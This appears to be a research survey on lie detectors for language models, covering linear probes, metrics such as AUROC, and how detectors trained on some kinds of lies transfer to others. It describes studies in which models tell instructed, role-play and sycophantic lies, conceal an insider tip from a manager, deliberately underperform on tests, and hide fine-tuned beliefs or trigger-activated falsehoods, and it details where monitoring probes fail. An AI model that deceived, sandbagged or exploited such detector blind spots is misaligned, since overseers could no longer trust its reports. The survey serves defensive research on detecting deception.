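# Diversity of training lies and how well lie detectors for language models generalize

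## Lie detectors and the lies they are trained on

A lie detector for a language model is a classifier that scores each of the model's answers, with higher scores for answers that are more likely to be lies. Some detectors use only the text. Others use the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, because lying may be detectable there even when the text shows no sign of it. A reliable detector would let developers and outside auditors question a model about its goals and monitor it for lies while it works.

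A lie detector learns from labelled examples, but good examples of the lies that most worry safety researchers are hard to find. These are lies a capable model might tell unprompted, to hide a goal or to look weaker on a test than it is. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the field lacks examples of this kind that anyone can label with confidence. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes a training set of 163,016 transcripts, some of them written by models. Because models rarely deceive spontaneously, the team used deception games, instructions to lie, pressure and disreputable personas to produce the model-written transcripts. Researchers therefore train detectors on lies they have prompted, and hope the detectors also work on the lies they could not collect.

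### What counts as a lie

Most of this literature defines a lie as a statement that a model makes while believing it to be false. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) point out in *Did you lie?* that this definition is broader than everyday usage, which normally also requires an intent to deceive. The definition still excludes honest mistakes, so a model that learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it has not lied.

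Hollinsworth and colleagues define a knowing falsehood formally. Let C be everything that precedes the model's final response r. The transcript contains a knowing falsehood for model M if r asserts at least one statement s such that Bel(¬s | C), meaning that M, given C, believes s is false. Oddly, s may be true, because a model that mistakenly believes s is false and asserts it anyway has still told a knowing falsehood.

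The hard word here is "believes", because nobody can look a belief up. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three kinds of evidence for one:

1. The context states the fact outright, for example in the output of a software tool that the model has just read and then misreports.
2. The model gives the true answer when the experimenter asks again with the pressure or incentive to lie removed.
3. The model's training makes the belief all but certain, because it could not have fitted its training text well without absorbing the fact.

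*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the neutral question and takes a model's belief to be whatever it consistently asserts when under no pressure to lie. A label based on a neutral question holds only for the model that answered it, so researchers have to ask the question again for each new model. When the context states the fact, by contrast, the transcript alone is enough to determine the label, and researchers can use the same dataset for any competent model.

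Strategic lies are the narrower class of lies that a model tells to serve a goal, without being instructed to lie. Smith and colleagues define a related concept, strategic deception, as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. A widely used test scenario broadly fits. A model working as a trading agent receives an inside tip, trades on it against company policy, and then denies having had the tip when its manager asks. No one told it to lie, although Smith and colleagues doubt that even this is a clear case of strategic deception.

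### Four sources of lies

A source, in what follows, is one dataset of lies and honest answers that a single method of elicitation produced. Four methods recur.

**Instructed lies** are the easiest to produce. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the standard method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. One copy of each example opens with the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After both, the experimenters paste in the same sentence opening, such as "The blue whale is the...", as if the model had written it, and record the activations. They label each copy by its instruction. These examples contain no actual lie, since the recording stops before the sentence becomes true or false. Another variant takes more work because the model writes its own answers. Cooney and colleagues take trivia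 questions, keep those that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and ask them again under one of 64 prompts that induce lying by direct order, pressure or role-play. They treat the correct neutral answer as evidence that a later wrong answer is a lie rather than a mistake.

**Role-play lies** are falsehoods the model tells because its assigned character or job calls for them. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt casts the model as a media relations specialist at a drug company. The company has recalled a painkiller because of possible contamination, but the specialist's manager would rather talk about packaging. When a member of the public asks why the painkiller was recalled, the model blames a packaging defect. The prompt gives the real reason for the recall, so a reply that contradicts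 it is labeled a lie.

**Sycophantic lies** are false statements made to agree with the user. For example, a model may name Canberra as the capital of Australia when asked plainly, but agree with a user who says it is surely Sydney. To label these lies, researchers run the model twice, once with a neutral prompt and once with the user's opinion added, and compare the answers. Hopkins and colleagues found that adding an opinion sometimes changes a model's answer at random, in either direction, so a rule based only on changed answers counts every accidental move towards the user's view as sycophancy. They therefore gave the candidate lies from all their settings to a second model, GPT-5, along with the ground truth, and about a quarter of the labels changed.

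Studying **trained-in lies** requires a model organism, a model that researchers have fine-tuned (trained further on a small set of examples) to show a known misbehaviour. Cooney and colleagues fine-tuned a model to assume that its user is a woman and to hide the assumption. When the user asks for a French translation of "I went to the bakery", the model picks the feminine form *allée*. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it replies that it has no information. The model also denies knowing things like the user's age or hair colour, and these honest denials serve as controls. To support the "lie" labels, the team kept only the runs in which the model's written reasoning showed a clear sign of the hidden belief.

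Some researchers doubt that role-play and trained-in falsehoods are lies at all, but detectors train on them regardless, because they are what is available.

### How a detector turns activations into a verdict

The standard detector is a linear probe, a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as input and leaves the model unchanged. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of activations, typically several thousand numbers long. The experimenter picks a layer and averages the vectors over the answer's tokens to get a single vector h per answer. In training, Natarajan and colleagues leave the last five tokens out of the average so that the probe cannot simply learn whether the finished sentence is true.

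The probe then computes a score,

s = w·h + b,

which means multiplying each entry of h by its own weight, adding up the products, and adding a constant b. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far along that direction the answer lies. A logistic function turns the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

Training consists of finding good values for w and b. With y = 1 for a lie and y = 0 for an honest answer, the logistic loss on one example is

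L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)].

An answer with a score of 2 has p of about 0.88. The loss is about 0.13 if the answer was a lie and about 2.13 if it was honest. Training adjusts w and b to minimize the total loss over all examples plus a penalty on large weights. The penalty is included because a probe may have thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples. Al Zami and colleagues note that when there are fewer examples than dimensions, many different directions fit the same training set. The direction that training finds may therefore have little to do with lying.

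Finally, the probe needs a threshold t, and it flags an answer when s exceeds t. A common choice is to set t so that the probe flags 1% of replies to everyday requests, where lying is not at issue. Running the probe takes one dot product per answer.

A second type of detector is the language model itself. Hopkins and colleagues end each transcript with the question "Did you lie?" and the options A (yes) and B (no), and fine-tune the model to produce the right letter. They use LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, with about 5,000 examples for each group of settings. The probability of A can serve as the lie score. This detector can use every layer of the network, whereas a simple probe uses only one. Asking the same question without fine-tuning gives the prompted baseline, and a trained detector that cannot beat it has gained little from training.

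### Measuring a detector

Three measures appear throughout this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1, while a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to rank honest answers above lies. Unlike AUROC, the other two measures require a threshold score above which an answer is flagged as a lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of lies flagged when the threshold is set to flag only a fixed share of honest answers, such as 1%.

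A small example shows how far they can diverge. Take ten lies and a hundred honest answers, and sort them by score. Suppose two honest answers come out on top, then all ten lies, then the other 98 honest answers. Every lie outranks 98 of the 100 honest answers, so AUROC is 0.98. With the threshold just below the lies, the detector catches all ten at the price of two false alarms:

| Threshold allows | Recall | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
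|---|---|---|---|
| 2 false alarms in 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 false alarm in 100 | 0% | 0.495 | 0.98 |

Cutting the false alarms to one requires raising the threshold above the second-highest score among the honest answers, and at that threshold the detector would catch no lies.

Real detectors behave similarly. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use software tools, reports a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a 2% false-positive rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. The last figure matters to anyone who wants to screen millions of conversations. AUROC is often the fairer measure for comparing what detectors have learned, and Hopkins and colleagues prefer it because a badly placed threshold can make a detector that ranks well look poor.

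A probe's false-positive rate also depends on the honest answers used to measure it. A probe that flags 1% of honest answers to cooking questions may flag far more of those a model gives under suspicion or pressure.

### The result that raised hopes of easy transfer

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues reported that very simple training data might be enough. They tried two training sets on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, one made up of instructed pairs like the blue whale example and the other of responses to simple role-play scenarios. They tested the probes on situations closer to the ones that matter, including the trading agent that conceals its tip and a model that deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous knowledge. AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, their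 probe caught 95 to 99% of deceptive responses. They also tried other ways of finding the direction w, such as the difference between the average deceptive and the average honest activation. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), plain logistic regression did best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated text.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the probe sometimes fired because deception was the topic, and they judged its performance too weak for a robust defence. Still, it ranked lies almost perfectly in quite different settings, though it was trained only on crude examples made for the purpose.

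Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce the published recall only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The probe judges an answer by its average score over tokens, so the threshold should be set from the average scores of ordinary answers. The code instead pooled the token scores from all those answers and took the 99th percentile. Correcting the calibration lowered recall on the role-play test set from 96% to 73.2%. The old threshold must therefore have been too low, and the true false-positive rate above the advertised 1%. The AUROC figures use no threshold, so the correction does not affect them, and they are the better evidence of some transfer.

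How well a probe generalizes may depend on the model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) used the same role-play data with a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its baseline probe reached an AUROC of 0.706 on one version of the insider-trading test and 0.874 on another, but only 0.606 on deliberate underperformance.

### General signal or patchwork

If a probe trained on one crude source of lies generalizes to some extent, the natural next step is to train on a mix of several sources. Suppose the mix contains all four kinds of lie and the detector does well on each. Two different directions w could produce that result. One follows a general feature that marks lying in any form, including forms absent from the mix. The other is a sum of components that each separate lies from honest answers in particular sources, such as one that responds to an order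 to deceive, one that responds to playing a character, and one that responds to agreement with the user.

A detector that has learned a general signal of lying and one that has learned a patchwork of cues from separate sources can score equally well on the training sources. The difference shows only on a source kept out of training, such as lies from a model that hides a goal of its own when no one has ordered it to lie, it is not playing a character and the user has not stated an opinion. The general signal would still be present in those lies, but the separate cues would be missing. The question is then whether adding kinds of lie to the training mix makes a detector better at ranking lies above honest answers for a kind that the mix leaves out, or only for the kinds that it contains.

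## How to test a detector on a kind of lie it has not seen

How well a lie detector seems to generalize depends largely on what data the experimenters kept out of its training. They can hold out individual answers, one whole source, or half of the sources, or they can test on data that other people made. A probe with an AUROC near 1 on the easiest of these tests can fall to chance on a harder one.

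### Random splits

The easiest test is to shuffle the examples from one source, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the detector can tell that source's lies from its honest answers, but not how it does so. If every lie in the source follows an order to deceive and no honest answer does, a detector that only recognizes such orders will score as well as one that recognizes lies.

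Random splits can also make the test too easy by putting transcripts about the same statement in both the training and test data. If the training data includes transcripts about "Fiji is a country", the detector can memorize that "false" is a lie when it follows this statement. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, prevented this by splitting their data by statement, so that all 6 to 12 transcripts about a statement fell on the same side. Scores on small test sets can also vary with the random seed. On the role-play data that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released, a random split left only about 17 honest dialogues for testing a probe on a much smaller model, and the probe's AUROC ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 across seeds.

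A random split does not test transfer, even when the data comes from several sources. If researchers mix four sources and hold back a fifth of each for testing, every kind of lie in the test also occurs in the training data. A detector can then score well by using a separate cue for each kind of lie, even if none of those cues works on a new kind.

An average over seen and unseen sources can mislead in the same way. For example, a detector might always score 0.98 on kinds of lie it trained on and 0.65 on the rest. On a benchmark of five sources, each with a different kind of lie, it would average 0.72 if trained on one source and 0.91 if trained on four, although it would be no better at detecting lies it had not seen. The average would rise only because fewer sources were left to test transfer.

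### One-to-one transfer

Researchers build a transfer matrix by training a separate detector on each of k sources and testing every detector on all k. The k scores on the diagonal come from training and testing on different splits of the same source. The other k(k − 1) scores measure transfer from one kind of lie to another.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released data on three kinds of lie: role-play, insider trading and deliberate underperformance. In five smaller open models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, probes trained and tested on the same kind have an average AUROC between 0.88 and 0.91. When the probes are tested on a different kind, the 30 scores, six for each model, average 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. Probes trained on role-play and tested on deliberate underperformance did worst, scoring between 0.157 and 0.273 in all five models, because they mostly ranked the lies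 below the honest answers. Reversing their rankings would raise the scores to between 0.73 and 0.84, but a tester would need labelled lies of the new kind to know to do that.

These figures may make transfer look worse than it is. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the responses and the small models only processed them, so a 1-billion-parameter model may have no belief about a statement that the large model knew to be false. The data also differ in format, with free-form dialogues for role-play and multiple-choice answers for underperformance. Even the smallest model's probe scored at least 0.99 within the underperformance data, which suggests that those lies differ superficially from the honest answers.

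Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues released in 2025, covers more kinds of lie. According to Al Zami and colleagues, it contains 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, split across seven datasets.

| Dataset | How the lie comes about |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The prompt orders the model to deceive, and it misjudges a statement that it otherwise judges correctly |
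| Convincing game | The prompt sets the model the task of convincing the user of something false about itself |
| Insider trading | A trading agent conceals its use of an inside tip |
| Harm-pressure choice | In a harmful context, the model picks a different answer to a hazardous question from the one it gives in a neutral setting |
| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it has shown it can answer |
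| Gender-Secret | A fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it |
| Soft-Trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a trigger appears |

Probes trained on instructed pairs had near-chance balanced accuracy on most of this benchmark's datasets when the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary answers. The best detector overall was a language model that read and judged each transcript, but it could not detect the lies in the harm-pressure knowledge report. This is unsurprising, because "I do not know the answer" reads the same whether or not the model knows. The standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Of the benchmark's own detectors, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself could detect these lies.

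Such failures could mean that the activations contain no sign of the lie, or that the probe learned the wrong direction. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) help separate these explanations in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" to transcripts from Mistral Small 3.1 24B, filled in the answer "No", and trained probes on the activations at the last token. Probes trained on other data scored between 0.12 and 0.55 on four of the Liars' Bench datasets. Probes trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half scored between 0.75 and 1.00. So the activations contain a signal that separates lies from honest answers, and the transferred probes missed it. That signal may not be the lie itself, since a probe trained within a dataset can use any quirk of that dataset.

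Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe for Llama 3.3 70B on each of six sources, five of the Liars' Bench datasets and a set of instructed pairs, and tested each probe on all six. The probes averaged 0.983 on the source they were trained on and 0.732 on the others, with 6 of the 30 transfer scores below 0.5.

Goyal and colleagues trained only on instructed deception, so their experiment is like a single row of such a matrix, repeated for four models. With the most training data and the fullest access to activations, AUROC averaged 0.99 on new statements of the same kind and 0.67 on three other kinds of lie. The second average combines very different results. On Llama, AUROC fell by 0.18 on the convincing game, where the prompt can also tell the model to lie, and the probe still worked tolerably. It fell by 0.49 on harm-pressure choice, which left the probe at chance.

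### Keeping sources out of a mix

A transfer matrix shows whether a detector trained on one kind of lie works on another, but testing whether mixing helps requires a detector trained on a mix. In a leave-one-source-out test, researchers train on all sources but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat until they have left out each source once. When Al Zami and colleagues did this with their six sources, the average AUROC was 0.850, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single source. This is evidence that mixing helps, but it doesn't show whether the improvement came from the variety or the extra data.

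The average from such a test combines results from several detectors. With six sources, there are six detectors, each tested on a single unseen kind of lie. To measure how one fixed detector does on many unseen kinds, researchers can train it on half of the sources and test it on the other half, as Hopkins and colleagues did. This test is harder because the detector sees fewer kinds of lie in training, and the result depends on which sources land in which half. Ten sources can be split in half 126 ways, and a lucky split might put a close match for every test source in the training half.

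The strictest option is a test set that other people built and the detector's designers have not seen. Unlike the other designs, it also guards against habits that one team brings to all its data, such as favouring one prompt format or having a single model write all the scenarios.

A detector's score on a held-out source still depends on whether that source is labeled correctly. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that existing model organisms often fail a check of whether they believe what they deny. If a detector does not flag a model that fails this check, the detector may have missed a lie, or the model may not have lied.

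### What the mix has to beat

A good held-out score for a mixed detector supports a claim about diversity only if simpler alternatives do worse on the same source.

One alternative is the prompted baseline, which Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors barely beat on kinds of lie outside their training data. Larger models given only a prompt often beat the detectors. A detector with an AUROC of 0.8 on an unseen source is therefore worth training if the prompted model gets 0.6, but not if it gets 0.85.

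Another baseline is the best single source. Al Zami and colleagues' figure of 0.732 averages over all single-source probes, including those that inverted. A mix of five sources contains the best of the five, and if that source alone would also reach 0.85, the other four have added nothing. This could happen. Al Zami and colleagues cite work by Ying and colleagues in which a probe trained on pooled data only matched the best probe trained on one setting. However, researchers who pick the best single source by its score on the held-out lies have used the test data to choose it, which gives it an unfair advantage over the mix. They can instead pick the source that transfers best to the other training sources.

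The most direct test of diversity compares a detector trained on a mix of sources with one trained on the same number of examples from a single source. If the mix has five sources of 600 examples each, the single source should have 3,000. Goyal and colleagues' results suggest also testing a smaller single-source set. Their probes kept improving on instructed deception as the number of transcripts grew to 3,000, but on unseen kinds of lie the AUROC held steady up to about 560 transcripts and then declined. In most cases more data lowered it, by 0.015 to 0.028 on average. They suspect that the extra data fitted the probe more closely to one kind of lie. A detector trained on the mix might therefore do better than one trained on 3,000 instructed lies but worse than one trained on 600.

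Finally, an AUROC of 0.5 may be the wrong baseline for chance. Al Zami and colleagues scored 1,000 random directions on Llama's harm-pressure knowledge report, and the top 2.5% had AUROCs above 0.926. The likely reason is that 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, while only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers are. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916, so any direction that responds to denials looks like a very good lie detector. When they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer.", the cutoff for the top 2.5% of random directions fell to 0.733, and a trained probe reached 0.779.

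### Three leaks

Information about the held-out source can reach a detector or its designers before the test. The score is then too high, and no one can tell from the results alone.

**The training data may include a dataset similar to the held-out one.** Both harm-pressure datasets in Liars' Bench draw their hazardous questions from the same collection. If a detector trains on harm-pressure knowledge report and is tested on harm-pressure choice, the type of answer is new, but the subject matter and the pressure on the model are the same. Instructed deception and the instructed pairs are similarly close, since both use a prompt to instruct the model to deceive. Al Zami and colleagues' six sources therefore contain fewer than six independent kinds of lie, and some of the 0.850 may come from training on datasets similar to the held-out one.

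Image recognition researchers have faced the same problem. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) includes a test in which each "domain" contains handwritten digits rotated by a different angle. The usual version rotates the same 1,000 digits for every domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regarded this as leaking test data, so they split the digits among the domains without overlap. The equivalent for lie detectors is to make sure that no trivia question appears in both a training source and the held-out source.

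**The test data influence the settings.** A probe's designers choose a layer, the tokens to average over, the penalty on large weights and a threshold. If they try several options and keep whichever does best on the held-out source, that source is no longer unseen. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They compared nine training algorithms on seven collections of images, hiding one domain at a time, and chose the settings in three ways:

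- by accuracy on spare examples from the training domains
- by leaving out each training domain in turn and averaging the scores
- by accuracy on examples from the hidden domain, which they called an oracle and did not consider a valid way to benchmark

One of the collections consists of coloured digits, where colour is a clue to the label but is not reliable across domains. An algorithm designed to ignore such clues reached 70.2% accuracy with oracle settings, against 58.5% for ordinary training on the pooled data. With settings chosen on the training domains, the two scored 51.8% and 52.0%, so the algorithm's whole advantage had come from using the hidden domain to choose settings. Across all seven collections, no algorithm beat ordinary pooled training by more than one percentage point on average, whichever way the settings were chosen.

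The choice of layer for a probe can matter just as much. Al Zami and colleagues built a direction from a model's role-play of honest and deceptive characters. In Qwen 2.5 72B, it transferred no better than chance through the first 70% of the network, but it reached an AUROC of 0.852 at one later layer. They found that layer only by looking at the test results, and they labelled the figure accordingly. Reporting that figure alone would have made the direction appear to transfer well in Qwen. AUROC doesn't prevent this problem, because researchers still have to choose a layer even though they no longer have to choose a threshold.

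Reporting the best of many runs has a similar effect. Goyal and colleagues trained each configuration 64 times. Their contour plots show the run that did best on the test set, while their line plots show the mean of all 64. The best run is a reasonable estimate of the most an auditor with given resources could achieve, but it overstates what to expect from a single run. If scores vary only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 64 runs will be nearly 0.05 above the average.

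One remedy is to use separate sources of lies for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) describes reserving one domain for choosing settings. With only six or seven sources of lies, reserving one leaves considerably less data for training and testing.

**Several sources can contain the same kind of lie.** Researchers can divide a dataset by topic, prompt or model and call each part a source. Cooney and colleagues asked trivia questions under 64 prompts, which could count as one source or as 64. EleutherAI, a research group that took part in Cadenza Labs' lie-detection competition *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), lists 23 development datasets for it and classifies 21 of them as "terse factual" lies, such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water. The 23 datasets differ mainly in which fine-tuned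 model told the lie. If a leave-one-source-out test held out one of the 21, the detector would still train on 20 datasets of the same kind.

### How much an average over five sources settles

Suppose a detector trained on a broad mix faces five held-out sources and its AUROCs are 0.92, 0.81, 0.74, 0.58 and 0.45. These numbers are invented, but the spread is no wider than in the real results above. The mean is 0.70. A 95% t-interval for the mean over n sources is

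mean ± t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the scores and t is 2.78 for five sources. Here s is 0.186, so the interval is 0.70 ± 0.23, or about 0.47 to 0.93. The detector might be worthless on a typical new kind of lie, or it might be excellent. More transcripts per source would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between sources. To narrow the interval to ± 0.05 with the same spread would take about 56 sources.

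The interval is also optimistic. It assumes that the five sources are a random sample of the kinds of lie that matter, but researchers tested on the kinds they could produce. Splitting the easiest source into four parts that each scored 0.92 would make the estimate even more optimistic, raising the mean to 0.78 without any change to the detector.

Comparisons between two detectors can be much more precise, provided both face the same sources. Add a second invented detector:

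| Held-out source | A | B | C | D | E | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow mix | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Broad mix | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.72 |

The broad mix gains between 0.01 and 0.04 on every source. Applying the formula to the five differences gives an average gain of 0.024, with an interval from 0.010 to 0.038. So five sources can be enough to show that diversity helps a little, even when it remains very uncertain how well the detector works.

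Published intervals often leave out the variation between sources. Al Zami and colleagues report that their role-play direction transfers better than single-source probes by 0.184, with an interval from 0.172 to 0.195. They computed the interval by resampling answers within the same datasets, and they warn that a single dataset can determine the result for a whole model. For example, their leave-one-source-out average rises from 0.850 to 0.915 when they exclude the harm-pressure knowledge report.

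For this reason, a report on a detector should give the score for every held-out source and draw attention to the worst one. In the invented example, the detector ranks lies slightly below honest answers on source E, so it would miss a model whose lies resembled those in E. A reader who saw only the mean of 0.70 would not know this.

### Aletheia's Quest

The largest outside test so far was Aletheia's Quest, a competition that Cadenza Labs ran in the summer of 2026 with the National Deep Inference Fabric (a research computing service) and the funder Schmidt Sciences. Nine independent teams made the datasets. Entrants submitted code, which the organizers ran on unreleased test data and ranked by average AUROC over all the test datasets. Detectors with access to the suspect model's activations competed in a separate track from those without it.

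During the contest, entrants could check their progress on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus, as often as every 30 minutes. EleutherAI's account shows why the organizers needed further data for the final ranking. A baseline in which a smaller model simply judged the transcripts had an AUROC of 0.961 on Iris, so a high score there was weak evidence that a detector was good. On Notus, the same baseline scored between 0.53 and 0.61. EleutherAI's two researchers tried about 290 detector variants and reached an average of 0.945 with access to activations, before a rival team, SAIN, overtook them on the last day with about 0.97. EleutherAI reports that by then, two submissions could differ by a few thousandths on the leaderboard but perform very differently on a kind of deception new to both.

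The group also tested five of its linear probes on a wider collection of deception datasets. All five did very well on some datasets, but each ranked lies below honest answers on at least one dataset, by more than chance would explain.

The final ranking used ten held-out datasets, and 30 entries competed in the track with access to activations. The winner's method has the suspect model judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues could run their detectors on only eight of the ten datasets, so they recalculated the averages for those eight. The top entry averaged 0.868, well short of the best validation scores. An ordinary probe that Al Zami and colleagues trained on instructed pairs averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth.

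A good result doesn't establish that a diverse training mix helped, because the fifth-place entry came close to the top with a single crude source. The competition also doesn't show what a broader mix would have added, since the entries differed in much more than their training data. The rankings use averages, and scores again varied widely across datasets. On seven of the eight datasets, the best entry scored above 0.86, with a high of 0.992. On the eighth, transcripts of Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which players bluff about their hidden roles, the best entry scored 0.610 and the probe trained on instructed pairs scored 0.505.

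## The view that broad training finds a general signal

A probe trained on one kind of lie often does no better than guessing on another. Supporters of broad training think this failure doesn't prove that models lack a general representation of lying, because a probe trained on a single source can learn a direction that works only there, even if a general one exists. They propose adding sources until the directions specific to each no longer fit the training data.

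### From one dataset to forty-one

The idea comes from research on factual errors rather than lies. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a single linear probe could separate correct from incorrect answers on any task. They first trained a probe on Llama 2 7B's activations for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The probe classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly but averaged 54% on eight other datasets, where guessing gives 50%.

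Liu and colleagues then trained the probe on 41 datasets from 14 tasks and tested it on the same eight datasets, which belong to three other tasks: answering questions from memory, completing sentences and summarizing. The probe's accuracy averaged about 70%, compared with 65% for asking the model whether the answer was correct. They chose the probe's settings without using the test tasks.

Two further experiments compared variety with quantity. In the first, they raised the number of training tasks in steps to 14, and accuracy on the unseen tasks generally rose. In the second, they varied the number of examples per dataset, and ten did about as well as 800. Across 41 datasets, that is about 400 examples against nearly 33,000. Each new task in the first experiment also brought more examples, but extra examples made so little difference in the second that variety is the likelier cause of the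 improvement.

Broad training did not close the whole gap, since adding training examples from the test datasets raised one type of probe's accuracy from 69% to 79%. The labels also mark correctness rather than honesty, so a model's honest mistake counts as incorrect. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the wrong answers in many of the datasets, and Llama may have represented some of them as true.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, ran a similar test on newer models. They compared a probe trained on TruthfulQA alone with one trained jointly on three datasets, always testing on a dataset left out of training. The figures are AUROCs averaged over three test datasets:

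| Model | TruthfulQA only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| GPT-2 (three sizes) | 0.500 to 0.509 | 0.503 to 0.561 |

These gains are large, except in the old GPT-2 models. They may be partly due to the choice of TruthfulQA as the single source, since its questions are unusual and probes trained on another single dataset might have transferred better. The averages also leave out a fourth test dataset, HaluEval, on which most TruthfulQA probes scored well below chance. A probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, and Cho and colleagues call the failure "one of orientation, not of absence". But as with the probes that Moustafa and colleagues trained within each dataset, the direction this probe uses may not work on other datasets.

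### How a single source misleads a probe

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones, which is the clearest case of a probe finding the wrong direction. *Truth is Universal*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler, explains this failure with two directions in the model's activations. The first separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The second also separates them, but with the sides reversed for negated statements. Both directions work on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those uses both.

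An invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose true and false statements differ by 2 units along the general direction and by 3 along the one that flips, with random variation of standard deviation 1 along each. If a probe's scores follow bell curves, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where d is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best probe for affirmative statements weights the two directions 2 to 3. A probe trained equally on affirmative and negated statements uses only the general direction, because the other one cancels out.

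| Training data | AUROC on affirmative statements | AUROC on negated statements |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Training on affirmative statements alone could have found the general direction, but another direction worked better for those statements. Training on both affirmative and negated statements slightly lowers accuracy on affirmative ones and greatly improves it on negated ones.

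Real activations behave similarly. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, at layers 4 to 10, probes trained on simple affirmative facts were nearly perfect on such facts but had AUROCs near 0 on the negated versions. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers worked on both.

Changing the labels can also help a probe generalize, without adding more sources. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, trained on a single set of trivia questions. They added "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to tell whether that word was right. Correct and incorrect answers appeared equally often with each word, so the length or style of an answer could not predict the label. On two unseen question sets and three small models, AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.74. These probes beat probes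 with ordinary labels in five of six comparisons, but the ordinary probes also read a different token, which may explain part of the difference.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, started from simple true and false statements and added questions that came with an order to answer incorrectly. They labelled every answer by whether it was true, whatever the order. On Llama 3.3 70B, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.976 on false answers from personas such as a flat-earther, though it had trained on no personas. A similar probe without the added questions scored 0.885. Both studies support the claim that failed probes had found the wrong direction, often because of a shortcut in the training data. But in both, a well-chosen change to a narrow training set did the work that supporters of broad training expect from variety.

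### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for a general direction that covers lies as well as errors. They argue that earlier researchers were wrong to treat failed transfer as evidence against a general direction, because the probes may not have found it. They propose that models have some truth directions that work in all domains, some that work in several, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain finds a blend of these directions, and how well it transfers depends on the blend.

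To test this, they collected true and false statements of five types:

- definitional, such as the number of sides of a triangle
- empirical, such as the capital of France
- logical, such as what follows from two premises
- fictional, such as who carried the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong

They added two sets of lies. For **sycophantic lies**, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated each question with a short biography of an expert who favours one answer. In a sycophantic lie, the model abandons its first answer for the expert's. The matching honest example has the same question and biography, but the expert favours the model's first answer. Llama 3.3 70B was sycophantic only 8.5% of the time.

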